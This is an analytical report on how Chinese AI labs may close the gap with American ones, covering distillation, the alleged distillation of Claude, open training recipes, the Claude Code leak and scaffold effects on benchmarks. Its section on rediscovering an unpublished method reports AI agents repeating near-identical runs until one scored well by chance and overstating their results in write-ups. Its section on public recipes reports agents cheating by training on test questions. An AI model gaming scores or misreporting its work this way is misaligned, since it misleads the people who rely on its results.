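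In a narrower field, correct answers from another source can replace the teacher's. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on finance questions. Training on the reference answers raised its finance score from 34.2 to 62.3, while training on a teacher's answers raised it to 58.7. But the reference answers also lowered its score on a set of general tests by 8.7 points, compared with 5.7 for the teacher's answers. When the teacher instead continued answers that the student had begun, the general score fell by only 2.6 points and the finance score reached 59.5. In this experiment, the teacher mainly helped the model keep more of its general ability.

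A model can also learn from its own answers if they are varied enough. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model generated its own training data. Sampling deliberately different approaches instead of independent answers raised one of its scores from 15.1% to 21.4%.

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, ran the largest controlled comparison of distillation with ordinary training, though they studied pretraining. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and measured how well each student predicted new text. Distillation on the teacher's full probabilities beat ordinary pretraining when the student's budget was modest. With enough data or compute, ordinary pretraining always caught up, though larger students needed a larger budget for this to happen.

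Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or will have other uses. If a lab has to train a teacher for just one student, it does better to spend all its compute on the student. Even when the teacher already exists, running it takes compute. Prediction takes about a third as much compute per parameter as training, so running a teacher ten times the student's size takes over three times as much compute as training the student.

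A company that trains on a rival's answers is in the favourable position, since someone else has paid for the teacher. But the study may understate what such a teacher can offer. Its teachers were trained on the same kind of web text as its students, so the students could eventually have learned the same things from web text alone. A frontier model's answers also contain solutions it found through RL, which might not appear in ordinary web text, however much of it a student trains on.

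### Choosing a teacher

The evidence is mixed on whether the best available model makes the best teacher. If it does, access to the American frontier is especially valuable. But Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher helps only up to a point, after which the student gets worse because it can no longer imitate the teacher well.

*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) found something similar with text from recent models. The researchers gave several teachers identical prompts, trained students on the answers, and tested them on CL-bench, which measures how well a model learns from material in its prompt. Kimi K3 was the strongest teacher, scoring 27.0, but its student was the weakest at 19.7. A mid-ranked teacher produced the best student, at 22.8. The students copied their teachers' style and length of reasoning. K3 did well with brief reasoning, but its student reasoned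 briefly and did worse, in one example skipping half of what the question asked for.

*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) had reported the opposite. It compared three teachers on the same prompts, and the strongest, an updated version of R1, produced the best student. All three teachers gave long, complete reasoning, which may be why strength mattered more than style in that comparison. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) compared a wider range of teachers and students and found that more accurate teachers did not consistently produce more accurate students.

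So a follower can't expect to match the leading model just by buying its answers and training on them. It has to find out which answers suit its own model, which is a post-training skill. The result also weakens any inference from which labs had access to which models. If a weaker teacher is often as good, a lab might do nearly as well using open-weight models.

### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of training on the answers of its model Claude, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a US House committee that month. In June, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told senators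 about a fourth company.

The counts below are Anthropic's allegations, and nobody outside the company has verified them. The token column is each count multiplied by 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the range Lambert used for MiniMax and Moonshot.

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 290–720 billion | Agents, software engineering, long tasks |
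| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130–330 billion | Coding agents, tool use |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Agents, coding, computer use, images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |

These amounts are small compared with a pretraining dataset but large compared with an SFT dataset. Even 85 billion tokens would be about half a percent of Kimi K2's pretraining data, while Olmo 3's SFT dataset had about 20 billion tokens, and CNAS cites an Epoch estimate of 6.4 billion for R1's. If the allegations are accurate, the text could have substantially changed post-training at three of the four companies.

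Lambert called DeepSeek's share negligible. Its volume alone doesn't prove that, because Epoch AI's figure is that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1 into other models. But DeepSeek's alleged exchanges served several unrelated purposes, and the company already had a strong reasoning model of its own, so they seem more likely to have been a small experiment, as Lambert described them.

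The accused companies have said little in response. Alibaba had not responded when the state-run Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder".

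A Reuters investigation in November provided evidence that doesn't come from the accusers. Reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and government documents for the article, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. In 2024, for instance, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and built 10,750 Chinese and English examples from them to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages for small Qwen models.

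The documents show that the practice is common and that Chinese researchers discuss it openly, but they are less informative about the frontier. The examples Reuters describes are narrow projects, often with small student models, and their teacher models were much weaker than the best models of 2026. None of them measures how much distillation contributed to a flagship model such as Kimi K3.

### How large the contribution might be

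Anthropic says that China's advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this and described distillation as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

CNAS makes the fullest case for a large effect. It mainly argues that well-funded companies in a highly competitive market wouldn't have put so much effort into distillation if it weren't worthwhile. It adds that some Chinese researchers describe their industry as reliant on such shortcuts, and that China has few companies selling expert-written data and RL environments, which suggests that developers get this material elsewhere. CNAS also expects the gains to spread, because once one Chinese company has absorbed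 them, others can distil from its open model.

The companies' effort shows that they expected a benefit, but gives little idea of its size. Answers are cheap compared with chips, so even a small improvement could justify millions of queries. The thin market for expert data is better evidence, because it points to something Chinese labs would have to replace. CNAS acknowledges that nobody has measured the gain.

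Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, thinks the effect of distillation "has been oversold". Millidge says text from a stronger model gives a student model a start on a new kind of task, and the large gains come later from RL on the student's own attempts. R1-Zero had no such start, so a lab could do without one. A lab could also let its model attempt each problem many times and train on the successes. Millidge adds that American labs get the same kind of material by paying human experts for worked solutions, and that China has plenty of experts it could pay.

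R1-Zero is good evidence that a lab can do without distillation in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It isn't a perfect test, because DeepSeek pretrained the base model on web text that very likely included answers from American chatbots. A small start before RL is also sometimes necessary, since one of Qu's models learned nothing from RL without it. How much Chinese labs need distillation therefore depends largely on how often their base models fail completely at the tasks they care about. Millidge says that this is rarely the bottleneck in practice, and that good environments and reliable grading are much harder to get. That seems plausible for trillion-parameter models on coding and mathematics, but less certain for long tasks in unfamiliar fields.

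Lambert's position lies between these, and moved towards Millidge's during the year. In February, Lambert thought that MiniMax and Moonshot could have meaningfully improved their post-training with the alleged quantity of text, but did not consider it crucial. By August, in *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argued that distillation was becoming less important. It was still useful for SFT and mid-training, especially when a lab entered a new field such as research-level physics, where American models were far ahead, but RL now accounted for more of a model's final performance. Lambert rejected the idea that Chinese labs were using the strongest American models as graders throughout RL, arguing that this would cost too much and help too little.

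Timing also limits the effect. Lambert thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have been a teacher for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. If so, K3's closeness to Fable 5 on some tests must come from older teacher models, other labs' open models or Moonshot's own work.

Lambert and Millidge both help build models at organisations that use distillation, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls. None of them estimates how much distillation contributed to a leading Chinese model. The experiments fit the sceptics' view better on easier tasks, where RL without a teacher recovers much of the gain, but they fit Anthropic's side better on speed and cost. Distillation with a few billion tokens brought Qwen within about 7 points of R1 on AIME, while large-scale RL left the same base model 33 points behind R1.

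### Why benchmark scores can't settle it

Chinese models are closer to American models on software and science than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. One would expect this if they had caught up through distillation, because answers in software and science are easier to collect and check. But CNAS points out that a company with limited resources would also choose to work on software and science first, because customers pay for them, so the pattern of scores fits both explanations.

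The history of the gap doesn't settle the question either. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, another Washington policy group, gives approximate values from Epoch's index. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 when R1 came out in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. R1's arrival could reflect distillation from o1, as OpenAI alleged, or DeepSeek's own RL, which its paper describes in detail and other groups have since used. Nobody has a record of how much distillation took place each month to compare with these figures. SCSP treats large-scale extraction as a serious threat, but says that the narrowing gap doesn't establish that distillation caused it, and that Chinese engineers have made real advances.

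Distillation can also make benchmark scores misleading. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do better on the benchmarks their developers had in mind than on other work. If so, a narrowing gap on public tests would exaggerate both how far the trailing labs have caught up and how much distillation helped them.

Measuring the effect of distillation cleanly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the text from American models. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at current scale, and outsiders have neither the base model nor the data. The result would also hold only for that training recipe, because using an American model to grade attempts lasting millions of tokens may help much more, or much less, than using it to write short solutions.

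Such an experiment still wouldn't divide the lead neatly between scale and post-training. The student trains on the teacher's text during post-training, so any improvement counts as a post-training gain. But the text is good partly because the teacher had a large pretraining run. A follower can therefore use distillation to get some of the benefit of another company's scale without owning the chips for such a run.

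### The gap without American models

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, proposed a different approach on 1 December 2026. They are interested in whether the United States could slow its own AI development without being overtaken, so they ask what the gap would look like if it did. They separate China's homegrown capabilities, which come from its own chips, talent and data, from those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased RL environments, espionage and the use of American models as research tools. They single out distillation because its influence could be significant and because it may be easier to stop than the rest.

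Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argued in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that an American slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from. The strength of that argument depends on how much of those companies' capability is homegrown, which can't be inferred from today's lag in months. Two followers could both be six months behind, one working independently and the other relying on the leader for every new skill. If the leader stopped, the first would catch up, while the second might stall just behind the leader.

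Epoch's figures can be used for a rough illustration of how far losing distillation would set a Chinese lab back. Suppose distillation cuts the compute the lab needs by a factor of three, the low end of "several-fold", and better training methods cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year, Epoch's central estimate. Without distillation, the lab would have to wait log 3 / log 10 years, or about six months, for better methods to make up the difference. Epoch's estimates range from twofold to fiftyfold a year, which would put the delay at about 19 months and 3 months respectively.

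A further six-month delay would roughly double the lag that most measures show for Chinese models. That figure probably overstates what American models contribute, because the factor of three compares distillation with no distillation. A Chinese lab that lost access to Claude could still use its own larger models as teachers, use Kimi K3 or other open-weight models, or hire experts to write solutions. In a field where every good teacher model is American, such as the research-level physics that Lambert mentions, those substitutes would be worse and the delay longer.

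## Published, replicated and leaked training recipes

A company that distils a rival's model gets the model's answers but not the training recipe that produced them. Sometimes the recipe becomes public because its developer publishes it, other groups work it out, or someone leaks it. If recipes account for most of a lead, the gap should then close quickly for anyone with a reasonable base model and enough compute to use them.

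### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The best-documented case is Olmo 3, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2025. Ai2 published the model's training data, code, logs and intermediate versions along with its weights, so anyone can see what each training stage contributed (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

Ai2 pretrained the larger, 32-billion-parameter version on 5.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, that took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the compute used to pretrain Kimi K2. Ai2 then continued pretraining on 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code, questions and reasoning, running this stage twice and merging the results. Finally, it used another 100 billion tokens to train the model to handle long documents.

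| Stage | Mathematics | Code | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 48.4 | 29.8 | 71.7 |
| Continued pretraining | 69.7 | 39.7 | 76.9 |
| Extension to long documents | 61.4 | 39.7 | 76.2 |

The two runs of continued pretraining used less than 4% as many tokens as the first stage but added 21 points in mathematics and 10 in code. This report counts those gains as pretraining, but they came from choosing data rather than from scale. Ai2 also included instructions and reasoning traces in the data to prepare the model for post-training.

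Ai2 began post-training with SFT on long worked solutions. It then used direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training that makes the better of two answers to the same prompt more likely relative to the worse one. The last stage was RL. After the first release, Ai2 continued the RL run for three more weeks and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

| Test | SFT | Preference training | RL (Olmo 3) | Longer RL (Olmo 3.1) | Qwen 3 32B |
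|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
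| Average of 16 tests | 70.0 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 75.9 | 75.1 |

The last row averages all the capability tests that Ai2 reported for these versions, including ten not shown. Preference training added 2.1 points, RL added 1.6, and the longer RL run added another 2.2. A third of the total gain comes from IFBench, while scores on science and general knowledge hardly changed. RL helped more after preference training than directly after SFT.

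SFT probably added more than any of these, but nobody can calculate its share from the published scores because Ai2 tested the base model on a different set of benchmarks. On MATH, the base model scored about 44% and the SFT model 96%. Much of that gain comes from inference compute, since SFT taught the model to reason at length before answering.

Comparing Olmo 3.1 with Ai2's previous model, OLMo 2, gives a rough idea of what the new recipe achieved without more scale. Both models have 32 billion parameters, and Ai2 pretrained OLMo 2 on slightly more text. OLMo 2's base model scored only 8 points lower on the mathematics suite (53.9 against 61.9). After post-training, OLMo 2 scored 0.9% on the 2025 AIME, while Olmo 3.1 scored 78.1%.

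A better recipe could also make up for a weaker base, at least in mathematics. K2-V2, a fully open 70-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, unrelated to Kimi K2, was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, using about six times as much compute as Olmo 3. Its base model scored 11 points higher than Olmo 3's on the mathematics suite. After post-training, K2-V2 scored 70.3% on the 2025 AIME, 8 points below Olmo 3.1, although Ai2's limit of about 32,000 tokens may have lowered its score. K2-V2 stayed ahead on GPQA and MMLU.

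### Six times fewer tokens

Ettinger and colleagues say that Olmo 3 narrowed the gap to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B while training on about a sixth as many tokens. The models have about the same number of parameters, so their pretraining compute differs by a similar factor. Olmo 3.1 scores slightly higher than Qwen on the 16-test average, but trails by 1.3 points if IFBench is excluded. It is also about 10 points behind on GPQA and 7 behind on LiveCodeBench.

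Ai2's SFT examples include reasoning traces written by other models, and the token count also leaves out the text and compute used to train those models. Ai2 could also build on datasets that other groups published in the roughly seven months between the releases of Qwen 3 and Olmo 3.

Olmo 3 seems to have caught up with Qwen 3 32B mostly after pretraining, on tasks that depend more on reasoning than on knowledge, so the sixfold saving shouldn't be credited to better pretraining. Alibaba hasn't released the base model of Qwen 3 32B, but even the base model of its older Qwen 2.5 32B scored higher than Olmo 3's in mathematics (64.7 to 61.9) and code (48.3 to 39.7).

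Following a known recipe was fairly cheap. Training took 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, including nine days of post-training, and would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The longer RL run added about 8% to the chip-hours. Ettinger and colleagues say the 56 days mostly reflect applying their best recipe, which they had developed on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. They still had to run the post-training stages several times to find settings that suited the larger base model.

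### Finding good reasoning data

Some of the material Ai2 reused came from OpenThoughts, a project to build public datasets for reasoning models. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 controlled experiments to find out which choices make a good SFT dataset. In each one, the researchers varied a single step, such as where the questions came from, generated 31,600 examples, trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them and scored it on eight tests. They kept the best option for each step before moving on to the next.

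The source of the questions strongly affected scores. The best set of programming questions gave an average programming score of 27.5, and one of the worst gave 7.0. There was no simple rule for picking a good source. In mathematics, questions written by a language model did about as well as questions written by people. Using the best one or two sources worked better than mixing eight or 16 for variety. Collecting up to 16 answers to each question was a good way to enlarge the dataset.

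The group also tried many ways of checking the teacher's answers and removing bad ones, but none improved the results significantly. Alibaba's QwQ-32B produced better students than DeepSeek-R1 despite scoring lower on the same tests. *Klear-Reasoner*, using different teachers, found that a stronger teacher produced better students, so a developer probably has to test which teacher works best for each model.

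Such choices add up to large gains. The project's 7-billion-parameter models, trained on successive versions of the dataset, scored 12.7%, 25.3%, 38.7% and 53.3% on the 2025 AIME. The last version had only about 20% more examples than the one before, so most of its gain must come from better questions and answers.

Guha and colleagues report that the final model, OpenThinker3-7B, beat DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model of the same size by an average of 12.4 points across 12 tests. That margin is probably too generous, because the two models started from different versions of Qwen and the group measured DeepSeek's model at 33.2% on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek reported 49.1%. DeepSeek's figure would reduce the lead on that test from 20.5 points to 4.6. On the 2024 AIME, OpenThinker3-7B is well ahead on either group's figures.

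The experiments also cover a limited range. The group chose each step using small datasets, a small student model and, in most cases, R1 as the teacher. It never had to reproduce the training of R1 or QwQ because it could download both models.

### How long it took to reproduce o1

OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 but did not publish its training recipe or show users the model's full reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, about five weeks after the full version of o1 reached developers. Other groups could then read R1's reasoning and train on it. Some early datasets, such as s1 and LIMO, contained only about 1,000 carefully chosen problems, but OpenThoughts' much larger set gave better results.

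| Model | Date | What the developer published | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | No recipe | 79.2 | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Weights and method | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | June 2025 | Weights, method and SFT data | 69.0 | 53.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | November 2025 | Everything from pretraining on | 76.8 | 58.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | December 2025 | Everything from pretraining on | 80.6 | 56.7 |

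These scores come from several groups' own tests, so small differences mean little. A well-funded company matched o1's mathematics scores within months, while a non-profit with a much smaller model and a fully public recipe took about 15 months from the preview. The non-profit's model was still 19 points behind in science, and R1 fell short on obscure facts. The AIME comparison may also overstate the later models' ability, because the 2024 problems had been online for well over a year by then.

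Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than R1, was the first model to pass o1 on Epoch AI's broad capability index, at the end of March 2025. It scored 144.6 to o1's 142.7, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Sixteen days later, OpenAI released o3, which scored 147.1. Google took a little over three months to catch up with the full version of o1, and by then OpenAI had nearly finished o3.

GPT-4 stayed at the top of the same index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. No model since has lasted anywhere near as long, and the median time at the top is about seven weeks. I expect this is partly because a lead based on a new recipe erodes faster than one based on scale, but more companies could also afford frontier training by 2025, which would shorten every kind of lead.

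### The Claude Code leak

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, by including a file in an update that let readers reconstruct the original program. According to *Inside Claude Code*, this exposed more than 512,000 lines of code, and users had copied the repository over 40,000 times before Anthropic took it down. *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*, from Engineer's Codex, describes how programmers soon translated the code into Python and other languages.

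The Claude Code leak exposed the scaffold, which is the software around the model. Fortune (2026) reported that the leak didn't include Claude's weights, though at least some of the product's abilities come from this software. The leaked code showed how the agent loops between the model and its tools, assembles each prompt, and organises memory in three layers. *Anatomy of the Claude Code Leak* compares the code to a kitchen's standard operating procedure rather than a chef's secret ingredient.

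Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what a rival gained by using the leaked code. The closest evidence is a test, described in the newsletter Import AI, of agents that optimise software for Huawei's Ascend chips. Researchers ran three models in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode. Claude Code gave the best scores overall, and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 did well in it, while GPT-5.6 did well in Codex. But the test compared finished products, and running GLM in Claude Code didn't require leaked source code.

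The gain may be modest. eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* points out that OpenAI had already open-sourced its own coding scaffold, so a rival had a good design to study. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5-Codex specifically for that scaffold. A competitor can copy the software in an afternoon, but it would have to do its own RL to get a model equally used to working in it.

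### Rediscovering an unpublished method

A recipe that stays secret can still spread if other people come up with it independently. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a small test of whether AI agents could do this for one training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method and asked them to invent a better one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

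Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes by acting as its own teacher. The agents could use any method that improved the scores by as much as SDPO did.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both agents also repeated nearly identical runs until one run scored better by chance, and they overstated their results in their write-ups.

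More surprisingly, knowing the method wasn't enough for agents to match the original result. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. Astra built its entry on a partial version of the method and got the best score of any agent, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO, got several bad results and gave up. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but that didn't close the gap.

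So a method can be hard to reproduce even with a written description, at least for these agents. Epoch's test is weak evidence about rival labs, because it covered a single method and had no human team working under the same limits. Labs also have experienced researchers who hear what others are trying, and they can spend far more than a few thousand dollars on compute. Many methods are also easier to guess once someone has shown that the result is possible. For example, DeepSeek knew from o1 that long reasoning worked before it had its own recipe.

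Agents do better when the methods are already public, but they still trail the labs. *ImportAI 449* describes a benchmark in which agents post-train small open base models. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, which closes 36% of the gap to the 51.1% scored by the versions that the models' own developers post-trained. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, and the developers presumably had much more time and compute.

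According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained the smaller Luna model inside OpenAI from a rather vague prompt. This is consistent with Epoch's result, because an agent working inside a leading lab can presumably use the lab's existing code, data and tests, the parts of a recipe that are hardest for outsiders to get.

### What papers leave out

DeepSeek's R1 paper explains the training method in detail, but DeepSeek didn't release the 800,000 examples it used, so OpenR1, OpenThoughts and other projects had to make their own. OpenThoughts' results suggest that this is a serious omission, because two groups could follow the same written instructions, choose different questions, and end up 20 points apart.

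Undisclosed pretraining data can also make a published method look better than it is. Ettinger and colleagues note that most open research on RL starts from models whose pretraining data is secret. If that data included the test questions, RL may only help the model recall answers from that data. In some experiments on such models, meaningless rewards worked as well as correct ones. A lab that applied the method to a different base model might then gain nothing. Ai2 released versions of Olmo trained with RL directly from the base model, with overlapping problems removed, partly so that researchers could check for this.

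Environments are even harder to share. A mathematics dataset needs questions and answers, whereas an agent dataset needs working computer systems, tools, tasks and a reliable way of scoring the results. Cursor's report on Composer 2 describes how the company built such systems, but readers can't download them or the private code Cursor trained on. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) have begun to study public training data for agents, a year after the same project's work on reasoning.

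Failed experiments are the least visible part of developing a recipe. Most papers present only the final recipe and a few comparisons, so a rival can't tell which obvious improvements the developer tried and dropped. This is one reason the 56 days for Olmo 3 understate what a newcomer would need. OpenThoughts is unusual in reporting its failures, including all the answer filters that made no difference, so other labs can skip those experiments.

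## Scaffolding and thinking time with the weights held fixed

A lab that can't reproduce a rival's training recipe can still try to get more out of its existing model by improving the scaffold or letting the model use more computing power on each task. Both can raise benchmark scores without changing the weights, so some of what looks like better training could come from a better scaffold or more computing power at inference.

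### A scaffold at work on one bug

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a task that needs a scaffold. An engineer complained that a job had reported failure after three attempts, although the second and third had succeeded. The cause was a build tool, which had translated one line of code in a way that made an early error persist in later attempts. To find it, an agent had to compare the source code with server logs that also contained unrelated warnings.

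A language model on its own can only write text, so it can't open the logs. The scaffold does this for it in a loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model the complaint, some general instructions and a list of tools.
2. The model writes a request, such as a search of the logs for an error message.
3. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The scaffold sends the whole conversation back, and the model writes its next request. This continues until the model finishes or reaches a limit on steps, time or tokens.

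Scaffolds differ in the tools they offer. The open-source mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines long, gives the model only a command line. Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, which the scaffold has to describe to the model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) counted 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.

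The model reads all of this again at every step, along with everything that has happened so far. If the instructions take P tokens and each of n steps adds a tokens to the conversation, the model reads

total input = n × P + a × n(n − 1) / 2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a scaffold with short instructions can still use many tokens. With one DeepSeek model, Liu and Han counted 104 steps per task in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. If each step added 500 tokens (an invented figure), the model would read 4.4 million tokens in Claude Code and 5.0 million in mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent also used the most tokens with this model in the actual tests.

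When a conversation exceeds the amount of text the model can read at once, the scaffolds Claude Code and OpenCode compress the older parts, while mini-SWE-agent stops, which ended 11 of 45 attempts in one run with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. When a reply reaches the maximum length, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't.

Checking the work also helps. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found that the odds of solving a software task were about twice as high when the model ran tests after its last edit. They held the scaffold, programming language and run length constant, but some tasks may be easier both to test and to solve.

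### Three ways to spend more compute on an answer

The simplest way to improve a model's results without changing its weights is to let it reason for longer before it acts, but this doesn't always help agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and found no improvement from the higher setting in 21 of them. But the "high" setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, and all the models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current models, which may reason for far longer.

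A second way is to run the task several times and keep one result. Ten attempts cost ten times as much as one, and there has to be a way to choose the best result. In software, the program's own tests can often be used for this.

The third is to have several copies of the model work together. The evaluation group METR uses a scaffold called Triframe, in which one copy suggests a strategy before every action, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the best-rated action. Claude Code has a simpler setup, in which one main agent can start helpers to search through code or plan the next steps.

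### The same model in different scaffolds

Cursor ran several companies' models on Terminal-Bench in its own harness and printed the scores beside the developers' own figures.

| Model | Cursor's harness | Developer's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 64.8 | 77.3 | +12.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.5 | 75.1 | +8.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.3 | 50.8 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.5 | 62.2 | +1.7 |
| GLM-5 | 59.6 | 56.2 | −3.4 |

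OpenAI's safety filters account for part of the two largest differences. Cursor counted three refusals by GPT-5.3 Codex and the five by GPT-5.4 as failures. Correcting for these would bring the scores to about 67 and 70 and shrink the differences to about 10 and 5 points.

The apparent lead differs greatly between the developers' figures and the results in Cursor's harness. GPT-5.3 Codex leads GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, by 21 points on the developers' figures but by only about 7 in Cursor's harness, even after the correction for refusals. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GLM-5 is instead larger in Cursor's harness, at 8.9 points compared with 4.5.

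Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0 on Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard when run in Anthropic's own Claude Code, but Anthropic reported 65.4. Such pairs of scores don't isolate the effect of the scaffold, because the developers may also have used different time limits, reasoning settings or numbers of attempts.

Controlled comparisons have mostly found smaller effects. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, a bare loop like the one described above. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of samples, about what chance would produce. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat the Triframe scaffold in only 14.5% of samples.

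Claude Code and Codex may have been at a disadvantage in METR's tests, because their makers designed them for users who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present. METR also used the ordinary GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had trained for Codex. METR doubted that the specialised model would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would be a large gain.

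Liu and Han's experiment has the best control because they also reran each model in the same harness with nothing changed. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on 45 hard software tasks. Changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the model in the same harness. Changing the model altered 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three runs of Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

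Forty-five tasks are too few to rule out a moderate effect, so Liu and Han ran four of the models on 447 more. Eight of the twelve differences between pairs of harnesses were within 5 points. The main exception was the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, apparently because OpenCode abandoned its overlong replies. But a DeepSeek model scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. The choice of harness often affected cost more than success. One GLM model cost three to four times as much per attempt in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain.

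Dan and colleagues found much the same with three open-weight models on 642 software tasks:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The first two models scored so close to 100% that a better scaffold could add little. Inkling had more room to improve, and its scores varied more. Here too, the scaffold affected token use more than scores, since Kimi K3 used half as many tokens per solved task in Pi as in mini-SWE-agent. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that token use varied even more on 50 terminal tasks, by up to fortyfold, while success rates differed by at most 8 points.

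Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, estimated how much of the variation on public leaderboards comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. Most models on SWE-bench Verified appear in only one scaffold, which makes the two effects hard to separate, so Bulut concentrated on models that appear in several scaffolds and scaffolds that several models share. In this SWE-bench Verified analysis, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14%, and the particular pairing for 5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the shares were 91%, 5% and 4%.

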